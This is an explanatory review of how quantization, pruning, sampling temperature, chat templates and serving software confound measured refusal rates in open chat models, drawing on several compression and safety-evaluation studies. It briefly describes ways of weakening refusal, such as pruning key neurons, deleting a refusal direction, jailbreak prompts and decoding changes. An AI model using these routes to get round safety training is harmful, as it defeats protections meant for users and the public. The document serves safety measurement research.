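# Quantization, decoding settings and serving configuration as confounds in measured model safety behavior

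## Copies of one model, and how their refusal is measured

Developers train chat models such as Llama and Qwen to decline requests for harmful help. To measure how reliably a model does this, researchers send it harmful requests and calculate the share it declines, called its *refusal rate*. Many people run their own copies of a released model, and they may shrink the file to fit a laptop, change how random the replies are, or use different software to run it. A model's *configuration* is everything about how someone runs it that is not part of its training.

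Changes in configuration can shift the average refusal rate across many models even if no model changes. Suppose the average for several thousand models in use falls from 88% to 85% over a year. Newer models may refuse less, but a change in the mix of copies could produce the same drop. If full-size copies decline 90% of harmful requests and compressed copies decline 80% (the figures are invented), the average falls from 88% to 85% when compressed copies grow from a fifth of the population to half. The drop could also be noise, if the test gives a slightly different result on each run. A factor like the mix of copies is a *confound* because it affects the same measurement as the thing under study, so an observer can mistake one for the other.

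A *population monitor* is a person or system that does this kind of tracking. It is useful to watch a population, and not just each new release, because open models descend from one another. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, can train them further on new data (fine-tuning) or combine several models into one (merging). *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes one such merge. The developers trained several specialist models from a common base. Then, for part of the network, if training had changed the same weight in two or more specialists, they averaged the changes. If it had changed the weight in only one, they kept that change at full strength.

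A model together with its fine-tuned and merged descendants forms a *lineage*. Descendants may inherit a parent's weak refusal, and tests of single releases will not show how common the weakness has become. *Trait drift* is a lasting change in the population's average, whatever the cause. One possible cause is *selection*, in which people copy or use models with one value of a trait more than others. If users prefer models that refuse less, average refusal falls even if no model's weights change. Before concluding that this has happened, a monitor has to rule out the possibility that people have started running the same models in compressed form. This is plausible because, according to *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), almost every widely used language model is a compressed copy, and people rarely repeat the safety evaluation after compressing it.

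### How a weight is rounded

Developers usually publish a model's weights as 16-bit numbers, and this full-precision version is the *original*. *Quantization* rounds the numbers so that they can be stored with fewer bits. A *build* is one file of a model's weights in one format, such as a 4-bit copy made by a particular tool.

Four bits can encode only sixteen different values. A quantization tool therefore splits the weights into small groups, gives each group a scale of its own, and records each weight as a whole number of steps on that scale. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the simplest version of the rule, for N bits, as:

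scale = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 2^(N−1)

Quantization then rounds each weight to the nearest whole multiple of the scale. For example, in a group with the weights −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, the largest absolute value is 0.80. At 4 bits the codes run from −8 to 7, so the scale is 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.10.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Value after 4-bit rounding | Value after 8-bit rounding |
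|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.331 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.119 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.038 |

The file holds the codes and the scale, and the software multiplies each code by the scale when it runs the model. At 8 bits, the scale shrinks to 0.00625 and the largest error in the group drops from 0.04 to 0.0025.

Group size matters as well as the number of bits. If the −0.80 weight were −8.0 instead, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Small groups limit this error to a few weights, but each group has to store its own scale, so a "4-bit" build needs somewhat more than four bits per weight. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) gives 32 to 128 weights as the typical range for group size.

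Some models have no 16-bit original to compare with. The released gpt-oss models, for instance, use a 4-bit format natively (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026).

### Common formats, and pruning

People who run models on their own computers often use llama.cpp, a free program whose files have the extension GGUF. In a build name like Q4_K_M, "Q4" means roughly four bits per weight, "K" marks a layout in which blocks of 256 weights contain smaller groups, each with its own scale, and "M" stands for medium, between a smaller and a larger variant. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, made thirteen GGUF builds of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights. The Q4_K_M build cut the file from about 15 GiB to 4.6 GiB, while the average score on five benchmarks fell only from 69.5 to 69.2. The smallest 3-bit build scored 65.5. These results help explain why 4-bit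 copies are popular, but none of the five benchmarks measures refusal.

GPTQ and AWQ choose better rounded values than plain rounding does. Both first run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights after each step, so that the layer's output on the calibration set changes as little as possible.

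AWQ starts from the finding that a small fraction of the weights, 1% or less, matters far more than the rest. Lin and colleagues rounded a model called OPT-6.7B to 3 bits and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Plain rounding raised perplexity from 10.9 to 23.5. Leaving the most important 1% of weights at 16 bits brought it back to 11.4. Models that mix precisions this way run slowly on real hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. This shrinks the relative error of those weights and also gave a perplexity of 11.4.

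Two builds can use the same number of bits per weight and still store different weight values. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made builds with AWQ, GPTQ and plain rounding, all using the same 4-bit layout with groups of 64.

Data centers often use floating-point formats, whose levels lie close together near zero and further apart for large numbers. According to *Dual Precision Quantization for Efficient and Accurate Deep Neural Networks Inference* (2025), the variant of FP8 most common for running models splits its eight bits into one for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. The 4-bit formats NVFP4 and MXFP4 have only the levels 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, times a scale. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *QATFactory* that these two formats also round the activations, the intermediate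 numbers that the network computes as it processes a text, whereas llama.cpp's Q4_K formats round only the weights.

*Pruning* removes weights instead of rounding them. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole components such as channels, attention heads or layers, as *ROSE* (2026) explains. The simplest method zeroes every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would leave two of the four weights above, −0.80 and 0.33, unchanged and set the other two to zero. Another method, Wanda, also considers how active a weight's inputs are, so it can keep a small weight whose input is highly active. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares the two criteria.

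### How a model picks the next word

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. A different opening word can therefore lead to a quite different reply.

Suppose a model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to a harmful request are 60% for "Sorry", 30% for "Sure" and 10% for "Well". *Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely token, so the reply always begins with "Sorry". The alternative is to draw the token at random, with two settings that affect each token's chance of being drawn.

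*Temperature* sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 lowers the chance of "Sure" to about 20%, and 2 raises it to about 33%. *Top-p* removes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, here "Sorry" and "Sure", and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which gives "Sure" a one-in-three chance.

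Developers use different default sampling settings. The K2-Horizon team evaluated most of its models at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 but lowered the temperature to 0.6 for the smallest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.99 for reinforcement learning, with the top-p cut-off intended to prevent an unlikely token from derailing a long task.

### What sits between the user and the weights

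A *serving engine* is the program that loads the weights, takes in requests and returns text. Well-known ones are vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The *host* is whoever operates the engine.

Engines save time by processing several requests together as a *batch*. The model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, compute two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Engines keep these in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache gets large in long conversations, so some engines quantize it as well.

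Serving optimizations are not meant to alter the reply, but computer arithmetic has finite precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* that software that fuses several operations into one can change this order, and with it the effect of quantization error.

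The *chat template* is easier to overlook. A chat model receives a single string of text, and the template adds markers to show where the user's message ends and the reply should start. These markers need to match the ones in the model's training data. The template can also add other text. Llama's inserts a date, which Kaya held constant so that runs would be comparable. Templates and reply formats do go wrong in practice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* supplied the base model's template for its 4-bit copy of Llama, and threw out one gpt-oss score because its software failed to parse the reply format.

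### The anatomy of a refusal test

A refusal test begins with a list of harmful requests. Some are direct, like those in AdvBench, which Kadadekar (2026) used in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. Others are *jailbreaks*, which use role play or some other pretext to get around the model's training. The tester sends each prompt to the model under fixed decoding settings and saves the reply. Kaya, for example, used greedy decoding and cut replies off at 128 tokens.

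Next, a *judge* labels every reply. The simplest judge is a keyword search for phrases like "I can't help with that", which wrongly counts a reply as a refusal if it apologizes and then complies. Most recent studies use another language model as the judge. Kaya's judge sorted replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent, and on jailbreak prompts the first two counted as fulfilling the request. The share of harmful requests that a model fulfils is its *harmful-compliance rate*, or *attack success rate* when the requests are jailbreaks. This rate and the refusal rate may not add up to 100%, because an incoherent reply neither refuses nor helps.

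Model judges make mistakes, and some of these are biased in one direction. Kadadekar had a second language model relabel 11,470 items, and it agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Kaya compared a model judge with human labels in a test that forced the opening words of each reply, and the two agreed on between 78% and 90% of replies, depending on the chat model. For one chat model, the judge labeled 21% of replies harmful, compared with 38% in the human labels. Much of that gap came from replies that the length limit cut off just as they began to comply, which were harmful according to the human labels but often not according to the judge. Switching judges halfway through a series of measurements could therefore produce a jump of that size even if the tested models had not changed.

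Testers also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts and be useless. They use harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Refusing these is *over-refusal*. Without this check, testers can't tell whether a build has become better at recognizing harm or just refuses more requests of every kind. Kaya measured over-refusal with the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest test and 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

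To compare two configurations, the tester runs the same prompts through both. The *shift* is the difference between the two refusal rates, and the *churn* is the share of prompts whose label differs. If ten prompts in a hundred go from refusal to compliance and ten others go the opposite way, churn is 20% and the shift is zero. Some churn appears even between copies that ought to behave alike, such as an original and its 8-bit build, or the same server before and after a restart. A *null comparison* tests such a pair to measure how much the labels change when nothing of interest has changed.

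## The view that compression weakens refusal

Many researchers who work on compressed models expect them to refuse less than the originals. One reason is that refusal seems to depend on only a few parts of a network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko note in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) that an attacker can undermine a model's safety training by pruning a small number of neurons. Deleting a single *refusal direction*, a pattern in the activations that separates refusing from complying, can do the same. Even light fine-tuning can weaken refusal by accident, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Q-resafe* (2025) that quantization changes the weights more than light fine-tuning does.

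Compression tools aim to preserve general abilities rather than refusal. GPTQ, AWQ and Wanda are usually calibrated on ordinary text, so a weight that matters only when someone asks for help with a crime will look unimportant. Developers then test the compressed model on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, which also leave out such requests. On this view, safety training is shallower and more fragile than the model's other abilities, so compression damages it first. Le (2026) writes in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* that aggressive 4-bit schemes "can substantially degrade safety alignment".

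If this view is right, refusal should fall after compression while the copy still seems to work. Copies that still work matter more to a population monitor because people keep and share them, whereas they delete copies that write nonsense.

### Builds that write well and refuse less

Kadadekar ran the most direct test of that second part, using six models with one to seven billion weights: two from Llama 3.2, two from Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Phi-2. Kadadekar tested each model in a series of GGUF builds down to 2 bits, plus 4-bit GPTQ builds of all six and 4-bit AWQ builds of five. Each of the 51 combinations of model and format received 735 quality prompts, such as summaries and questions, and 468 safety prompts, including AdvBench requests and jailbreaks. One of the quality scores, BERTScore, measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer.

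Kadadekar calls a build a *hidden danger* if its quality is at most 2 points below the baseline while its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. Anyone who tested only quality would approve such a build. Nine builds met this definition, and Mistral-7B at Q2_K narrowly missed it.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
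| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are on the list, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B are not on it because they lost quality and refusal together. Kadadekar also checked whether any quality score could replace a safety test. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved in the same direction in some models and in opposite directions in others.

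In GGUF builds at 4 bits and above, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points, as scored by a language-model judge. The largest change was 8 points at 3 bits and 16 at 2 bits. The 4-bit GGUF build of Llama-3.2-1B refused about as often as the baseline, while the refusal rates of the model's 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds fell by more than 60 points.

The number of bits can't explain that gap, but differences in rounding method or software could. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp and the others in two different programs. Judging by the row counts, the baselines seem to have come from the GGUF series. If so, the AWQ and GPTQ builds differed from their baselines in serving engine, and perhaps chat template, as well as rounding. The 8-point gain in BERTScore for the smallest Llama is weak evidence of this, since rounding has no obvious way to make a model write better. Refusal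 tests on 16-bit copies in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would separate the effects of rounding from those of software.

Judge error is a less likely explanation for the big losses. The second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 91% of the AdvBench replies and 86% of the jailbreak replies, and none of the ten builds changed class under its labels. Where the two disagreed, Sonnet was mostly stricter about harmful answers that included disclaimers. The smaller losses are less certain. By the first judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the table would not reach the 10-point threshold.

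Kadadekar also looked inside 17 of the copies for signs of a thin layer. The neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, as the view predicts. But the ratio was no higher in the copies that stopped refusing than in the ones that didn't. The refusal direction hardly changed in any copy, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97. Kadadekar cites *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) as earlier evidence that this direction can survive quantization even when the model refuses less often.

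The wording of refusals was a better guide. Builds that lost refusals tended to drop their stock opening phrase and start their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on four such features flagged all ten builds in the table and left 23 of the 45 compressed builds unflagged, although Kadadekar tuned it on the same builds.

### Builds that do not work at all

The main objection to results like these is that some public files are broken, and a broken file can look like a model that has lost its refusals. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested whether 305 builds from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, could write short Python functions. Patodiya screened them all on 15 tasks and ran the ones that looked faulty on a full set of 164. Seven builds solved six tasks or fewer, and all seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with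 at most four billion weights. They produced text at normal speed, some of it fluent, without crashing or refusing, and a keyword judge would count text like that as compliance.

Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights and got identical stored values, so the files weren't corrupt. Their maker had quantized them without calibration. Adding calibration raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from zero solved tasks to between 76 and 113 at three of its four failing quantization levels. But the same uncalibrated recipe left the 1.5-billion-parameter version usable, so a monitor can't spot a broken build from its recipe alone.

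Breakage may well explain the builds whose quality and refusal collapsed together. It is a poor explanation for the AWQ and GPTQ builds whose quality held, since those methods use calibration data and the builds were 4-bit. The case is less clear for one of Kadadekar's "hidden dangers", Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S, because Ollama's copy of the same model in the same format is among the broken files. Ollama's copy solved 6 of the 164 tasks, while Kadadekar's build scored slightly above its baseline on BERTScore. If the two files are alike, BERTScore failed to detect a serious loss of ability, and a steady score is weaker evidence that a build kept its quality.

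A missing chat template can also be mistaken for compression damage. Patodiya found two community builds of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that solved only 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the correct template, the same builds solved 98 and 101.

### Quantization methods that also train

Chen and colleagues quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct to 4 and 8 bits and found weaker refusal under every method they tried, but all of the methods except AWQ train the model as well as rounding it. The others, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, were fine-tuned in this study on ten examples from one of three sets: ordinary harmless conversations, harmless instructions paired with replies meant to make the model more compliant, or harmful requests with harmful answers.

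The original Llama fulfilled 0.3% of the harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization with the harmless examples, the figure was 17% for LLM-QAT, 19% for AQLM and 42% for QLoRA. With the openly harmful examples, it was between 71% and 85%. Scores for general usefulness fell only modestly, so someone who downloaded a build made this way would not detect the change from ordinary benchmarks.

These losses probably come from the training. If rounding were the cause, the 8-bit copies should have stayed close to the original, because rounding errors at 8 bits are about a sixteenth as large as at 4 bits. Yet with harmless examples, the 8-bit copies fulfilled 15%, 17% and 42% of the requests. A monitor should therefore treat such builds as fine-tuned descendants of the model, even if their names include only a number of bits.

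AWQ is the only method in the study that isolates the effect of rounding. Chen and colleagues tested it at a temperature of 0.95, and the 4-bit Llama build fulfilled 42.4% of harmful requests. The original model fulfilled 29.8% with the same sampling, so that is the right baseline, rather than 0.3%. The rise was therefore about 13 points for Llama. Gemma's rate rose by 8 or 9 points, from 9.4% to 17.9%. Most of Llama's rise also appeared at 8 bits (39.1%), where Kadadekar's GGUF builds barely changed. Some of the rise may be random variation between sampled runs.

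### Languages other than English

Developers often put less work into safety training in languages other than English, so refusal might be weakest in those languages. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. They compared *static* quantization, which fixes its scales before the model runs, with *dynamic* quantization, which computes the scales for the activations as the model runs. GPTQ and AWQ are static, and the FP8 format in their tests was dynamic. The table gives the percentage of replies that a language-model judge labeled safe.

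| Model and language | Original | FP8 | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 82.3 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 30.4 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 79.2 | 77.6 | 72.3 |

Results in English changed little, while those in Korean and Arabic got worse under AWQ and especially under GPTQ. Monitoring only in English would miss most of this decline.

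The largest drops are hard to interpret, though. The judge could also label nonsensical or off-topic replies invalid, so a lower share of safe replies may partly reflect more garbled ones. The GPTQ build of Llama also fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on a multiple-choice safety test, which suggests broader damage. Qwen's GPTQ build fits the view better, because it lost only about 2 points on that test, but its share of safe replies fell 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic.

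Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods are more stable. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of dynamic quantization from that of bit width, since both dynamic methods used 8 bits and GPTQ and AWQ used 4. SmoothQuant, a static 8-bit method, was almost as stable as the dynamic ones on Llama and Qwen.

Gemma quantized with SmoothQuant produced only invalid text, yet two automatic classifiers scored it as fulfilling 100% of harmful requests, compared with 5% and 9% for the original model. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded it, but monitoring based only on the scores would have shown a model that no longer refused any harmful requests.

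They also tried a repair that kept the 60% of weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounded the rest with AWQ. In Arabic, the repaired Llama gave safe replies to 89% of the requests, compared with 32% for the original. If the two copies differ only in the rounding of the other 40% of weights, that rounding raised the rate of safe replies by 57 percentage points, the opposite of what the view predicts.

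### What pruning does to refusal

Pruning deletes weights outright, so it might seem the compression method most likely to destroy refusal behavior. Early comparisons did find it riskier than quantization. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three models with 13 billion weights each and scored them on eight measures of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Pruning half the weights lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three measures, while quantizing Llama 2 Chat to 4 bits lowered no score by 5 points or more. *LLMCBench* (2024) also gave quantization higher trust scores than pruning.

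The same study contains an early example of a compressed model losing safety while keeping most of its measured ability. At 3 bits, the GPTQ build of Llama 2 Chat lost about 50 points on toxicity but only about 8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, while less compressed copies answered between 10% and 60%. However, it also ignored formatting instructions. Hong and colleagues suspect that it had lost much of its ability to follow any instructions, including the instruction to avoid toxic content. MMLU doesn't test that ability, so refusal may have failed as part of a wider loss that the MMLU score didn't reflect.

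Light pruning can make a model refuse harmful requests more often. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights from three 7-billion-weight chat models. They then tested the models on 225 harmful tasks placed inside ten jailbreak prompts. Llama-2 Chat refused more often with up to 20% of those weights removed, and its refusal rate rose by 8.5% on average across five kinds of harm. At 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Mistral, which had refused little before pruning, barely changed. Hasan and colleagues propose that pruned models refuse more because they pay less attention to the jailbreak's pretext. General benchmark scores hardly changed, so the extra refusals don't seem to come from a failure to understand the prompts.

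Most pruning for efficiency removes more than that, and recent studies show ability declining along with safety. *UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets and concluded that good performance after compression doesn't show that safety has survived. But performance held up only on some tests. After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score. Compression papers report knowledge benchmarks most often, so the claim that safety fails before ability may refer only to the ability that compression damages least.

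Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tested the order of damage more directly by deleting whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The unpruned models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones between 29% and 51%. Taken alone, this drop strongly supports the view, but the pruned models also kept at most 5% of their score for calling software tools and at most 7% for math. With scores corrected for chance, safety was on average the second least damaged of the six abilities measured.

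People who delete layers usually retrain the model briefly afterwards, and the data for that step had a large effect on refusal. Two people could therefore prune the same layers and publish models that refuse at very different rates. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mix that included safety examples, the pruned model again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. After retraining on a mix without them, it refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones.

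Pruning can also raise refusal if someone chooses the weights for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights tied to unsafe behavior raised the refusal rate on one test from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar experiment using a jailbreak that supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Pruning the weights behind harmful text increased refusal in models with safety training and reduced it in models without it. These results show that removing weights doesn't always weaken refusal, but they are a poor guide to the pruned copies in circulation, because people who prune to save memory don't choose weights this way.

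During fine-tuning, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually removed the neurons that refusal depended on and trained the rest of the network to refuse without them. In tests on four models, this cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90% and made the models much harder to break by pruning. How much refusal a model loses to compression may therefore depend on how its developer trained it, so a correction based on the loss measured in one model family may not fit another.

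## The view that ordinary compression changes little and sampling changes more

A rival view holds that the 8-bit and 4-bit copies most people use, made with standard tools, refuse about as often as the original models, and that sampling, the way the software picks each word, affects refusals more.

The argument rests on how each setting affects the choice of the next token. The model from earlier gives "Sorry" a 60% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request and "Sure" a 30% chance. If rounding moves these figures to 56% and 34%, greedy decoding still picks "Sorry" because it is the most likely token. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 1 raises the chance of "Sure" from zero to 30%, even with the original weights. Rounding can change the first word of a greedy reply only if two openings were almost tied, and the change can go in either direction.

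Sampling can change many answers while barely changing the overall compliance rate. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of complying with each of 90 harmful prompts and a 70% chance with each of another ten, and greedy decoding always produces the likelier response. The model then complies with ten prompts under greedy decoding and with 11.5 on average under sampling. The rate rises by only 1.5 points, yet two sampled runs would disagree on about 13 of the hundred prompts. On this view, 4-bit builds will rarely shift the refusal rate, and sampling will change many individual answers even where the rate holds steady.

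### A test that varied both settings

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested both predictions in one experiment. They ran nine chat models from six families at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 from each of the 161 configurations.

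At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safety and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

This is reassuring for someone choosing a build, but less so for a population monitor, because a fall in attack success is also a shift, and the count of seven includes both falls and cases of no change. If the other eight models had not changed, the rise in SmolLM3, the exception, would have raised the average of the nine by about 2 points, enough to look like slow trait drift.

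The experiment also paired each precision with its own rounding method, so it did not test 4-bit GPTQ, which did more damage than AWQ in the Korean and Arabic tests by Al Hakim and colleagues. Its AWQ results are hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's, in which the refusal rate of a 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 62 points. The difference in models, or a possible difference in software within Kadadekar's tests, may explain some of the conflict.

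Temperature had the larger effect on individual answers. In vulnerable models, the share of decisions that flipped rose sharply with temperature, reaching 53.0% at temperature 1, even when average attack success changed only modestly.

Prasad and Pal also checked whether the two settings make each other worse. The usual way to do this is to compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

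compounding = rise with both changes − (rise from quantization alone + rise from temperature alone)

Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against the original model at temperature 0, 14% against the 4-bit build at temperature 0, and 16% against the original at temperature 1. If the effects add up, 20% should succeed against the 4-bit build at temperature 1. A result of 25% would mean compounding of +5 points, and 17% would mean −3 points.

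Prasad and Pal's Compound Degradation Index compares the combined damage from quantization and high-temperature sampling with the sum of their separate effects. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, meaning that a 4-bit model sampled at high temperature usually degraded less than that sum would predict. Someone monitoring a model therefore can't measure the two effects separately and add them, because the total would often be too large.

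### How often a repeated prompt gets a different answer

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, examined sampling more closely by sending 876 harmful requests, from AdvBench and a similar set called HarmBench, to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model classified each of the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying.

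Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* for a prompt is the share of its replies that have the most common label:

stability index = number of replies with the most common label ÷ total number of replies

Of 20 replies to one request for copyrighted text, 11 partly complied, 7 complied and 2 refused. The index is the share of replies with the most common label, here 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55. With three labels, it runs from about one third to 1. It measures consistency rather than safety, because a model that complied all 20 times would also score 1.

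Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 replies. The table breaks the results down by temperature. Its last two columns, which cover only Llama-3.1-8B, give the share of prompts on which the label from one reply, or the majority label from three, matched the majority label from all five.

| Temperature | Prompts with more than one label in five replies (range over four models) | Agreement using one reply | Agreement using three replies |
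|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–12% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 10–18% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 11–20% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 13–24% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

To label at least 97% of prompts correctly, a tester needs one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and more than three at 0.7 or 1. Larsen recommends all five at the higher temperatures, but the majority of those five replies is also what defines the correct label, so the real requirement could be higher. When Larsen mixed replies from all four temperatures, ten replies per prompt gave 97.8% agreement with the full set of twenty.

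Some labels changed even at temperature 0, partly because of judge noise and partly because of small numerical differences between runs. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, and the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of those prompts.

The flip rates also overstate how often models switch between refusing and giving dangerous help, because many of the flips were between refusing and partly complying. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Replies to requests for copyrighted text were especially inconsistent. Of these requests, 89% had an index below 0.8, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen's 28% and Prasad and Pal's 53% are not directly comparable, because a flip rate also grows with the number of replies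 per prompt, as each reply is another chance for a different label.

Estimating only the average rate requires fewer replies per prompt, because errors on individual prompts largely cancel. Kaya ran the original Llama-3.2-3B twice at temperature 0.7 on 562 harmful requests, with the opening words of a compliant reply already supplied. The two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts. Even with that much disagreement, chance alone would typically make their overall rates differ by only about 2 percentage points.

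Kaya's sampled runs also allow a direct comparison of sampling with compression. The original Llama and its 4-bit build differed on 19.4% of prompts, hardly more than two runs of the original did. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% between two runs of the original and 18.1% between the original and the 4-bit build. Neither increase was statistically significant, which supports the view that sampling changes more answers than compression does. But Kaya also found that the 4-bit Qwen's labels varied more over three runs than the original's, with an average per-prompt variance of 0.103 compared with 0.075. The 4-bit Llama showed no clear difference from its original.

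### Whether temperature moves the average

The evidence that sampling changes the refusal rate itself is less consistent. Huang and others found in 2023 that changing decoding settings such as temperature could substantially raise the rate of harmful replies from aligned models, as Howard, Su and colleagues recount in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that the higher temperature always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. In Larsen's tests, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%.

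Larsen suspects that the models wrote less coherent replies at that temperature, and that these replies neither helped nor properly refused. This is plausible because Larsen used no top-p cut-off. If so, the result depends on how the tester counts garbled text. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test with 440 unsafe instructions, counts a reply as fulfilling a request only if it contains substantial content that helps with it, and counts everything else as refusal. Under that rule, a model that produces nonsense at high temperature seems to have become safer.

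Howard and colleagues reduced this problem with filters similar to top-p, which keep text readable at much higher temperatures. They tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful. For prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, sampling at temperature 2 still produced a refusal 91.9% of the time on average, ranging from 84% to 98%. The overall refusal rate didn't necessarily fall by 8 points, because this figure leaves out prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding, and sampling may have turned some of those answers into refusals.

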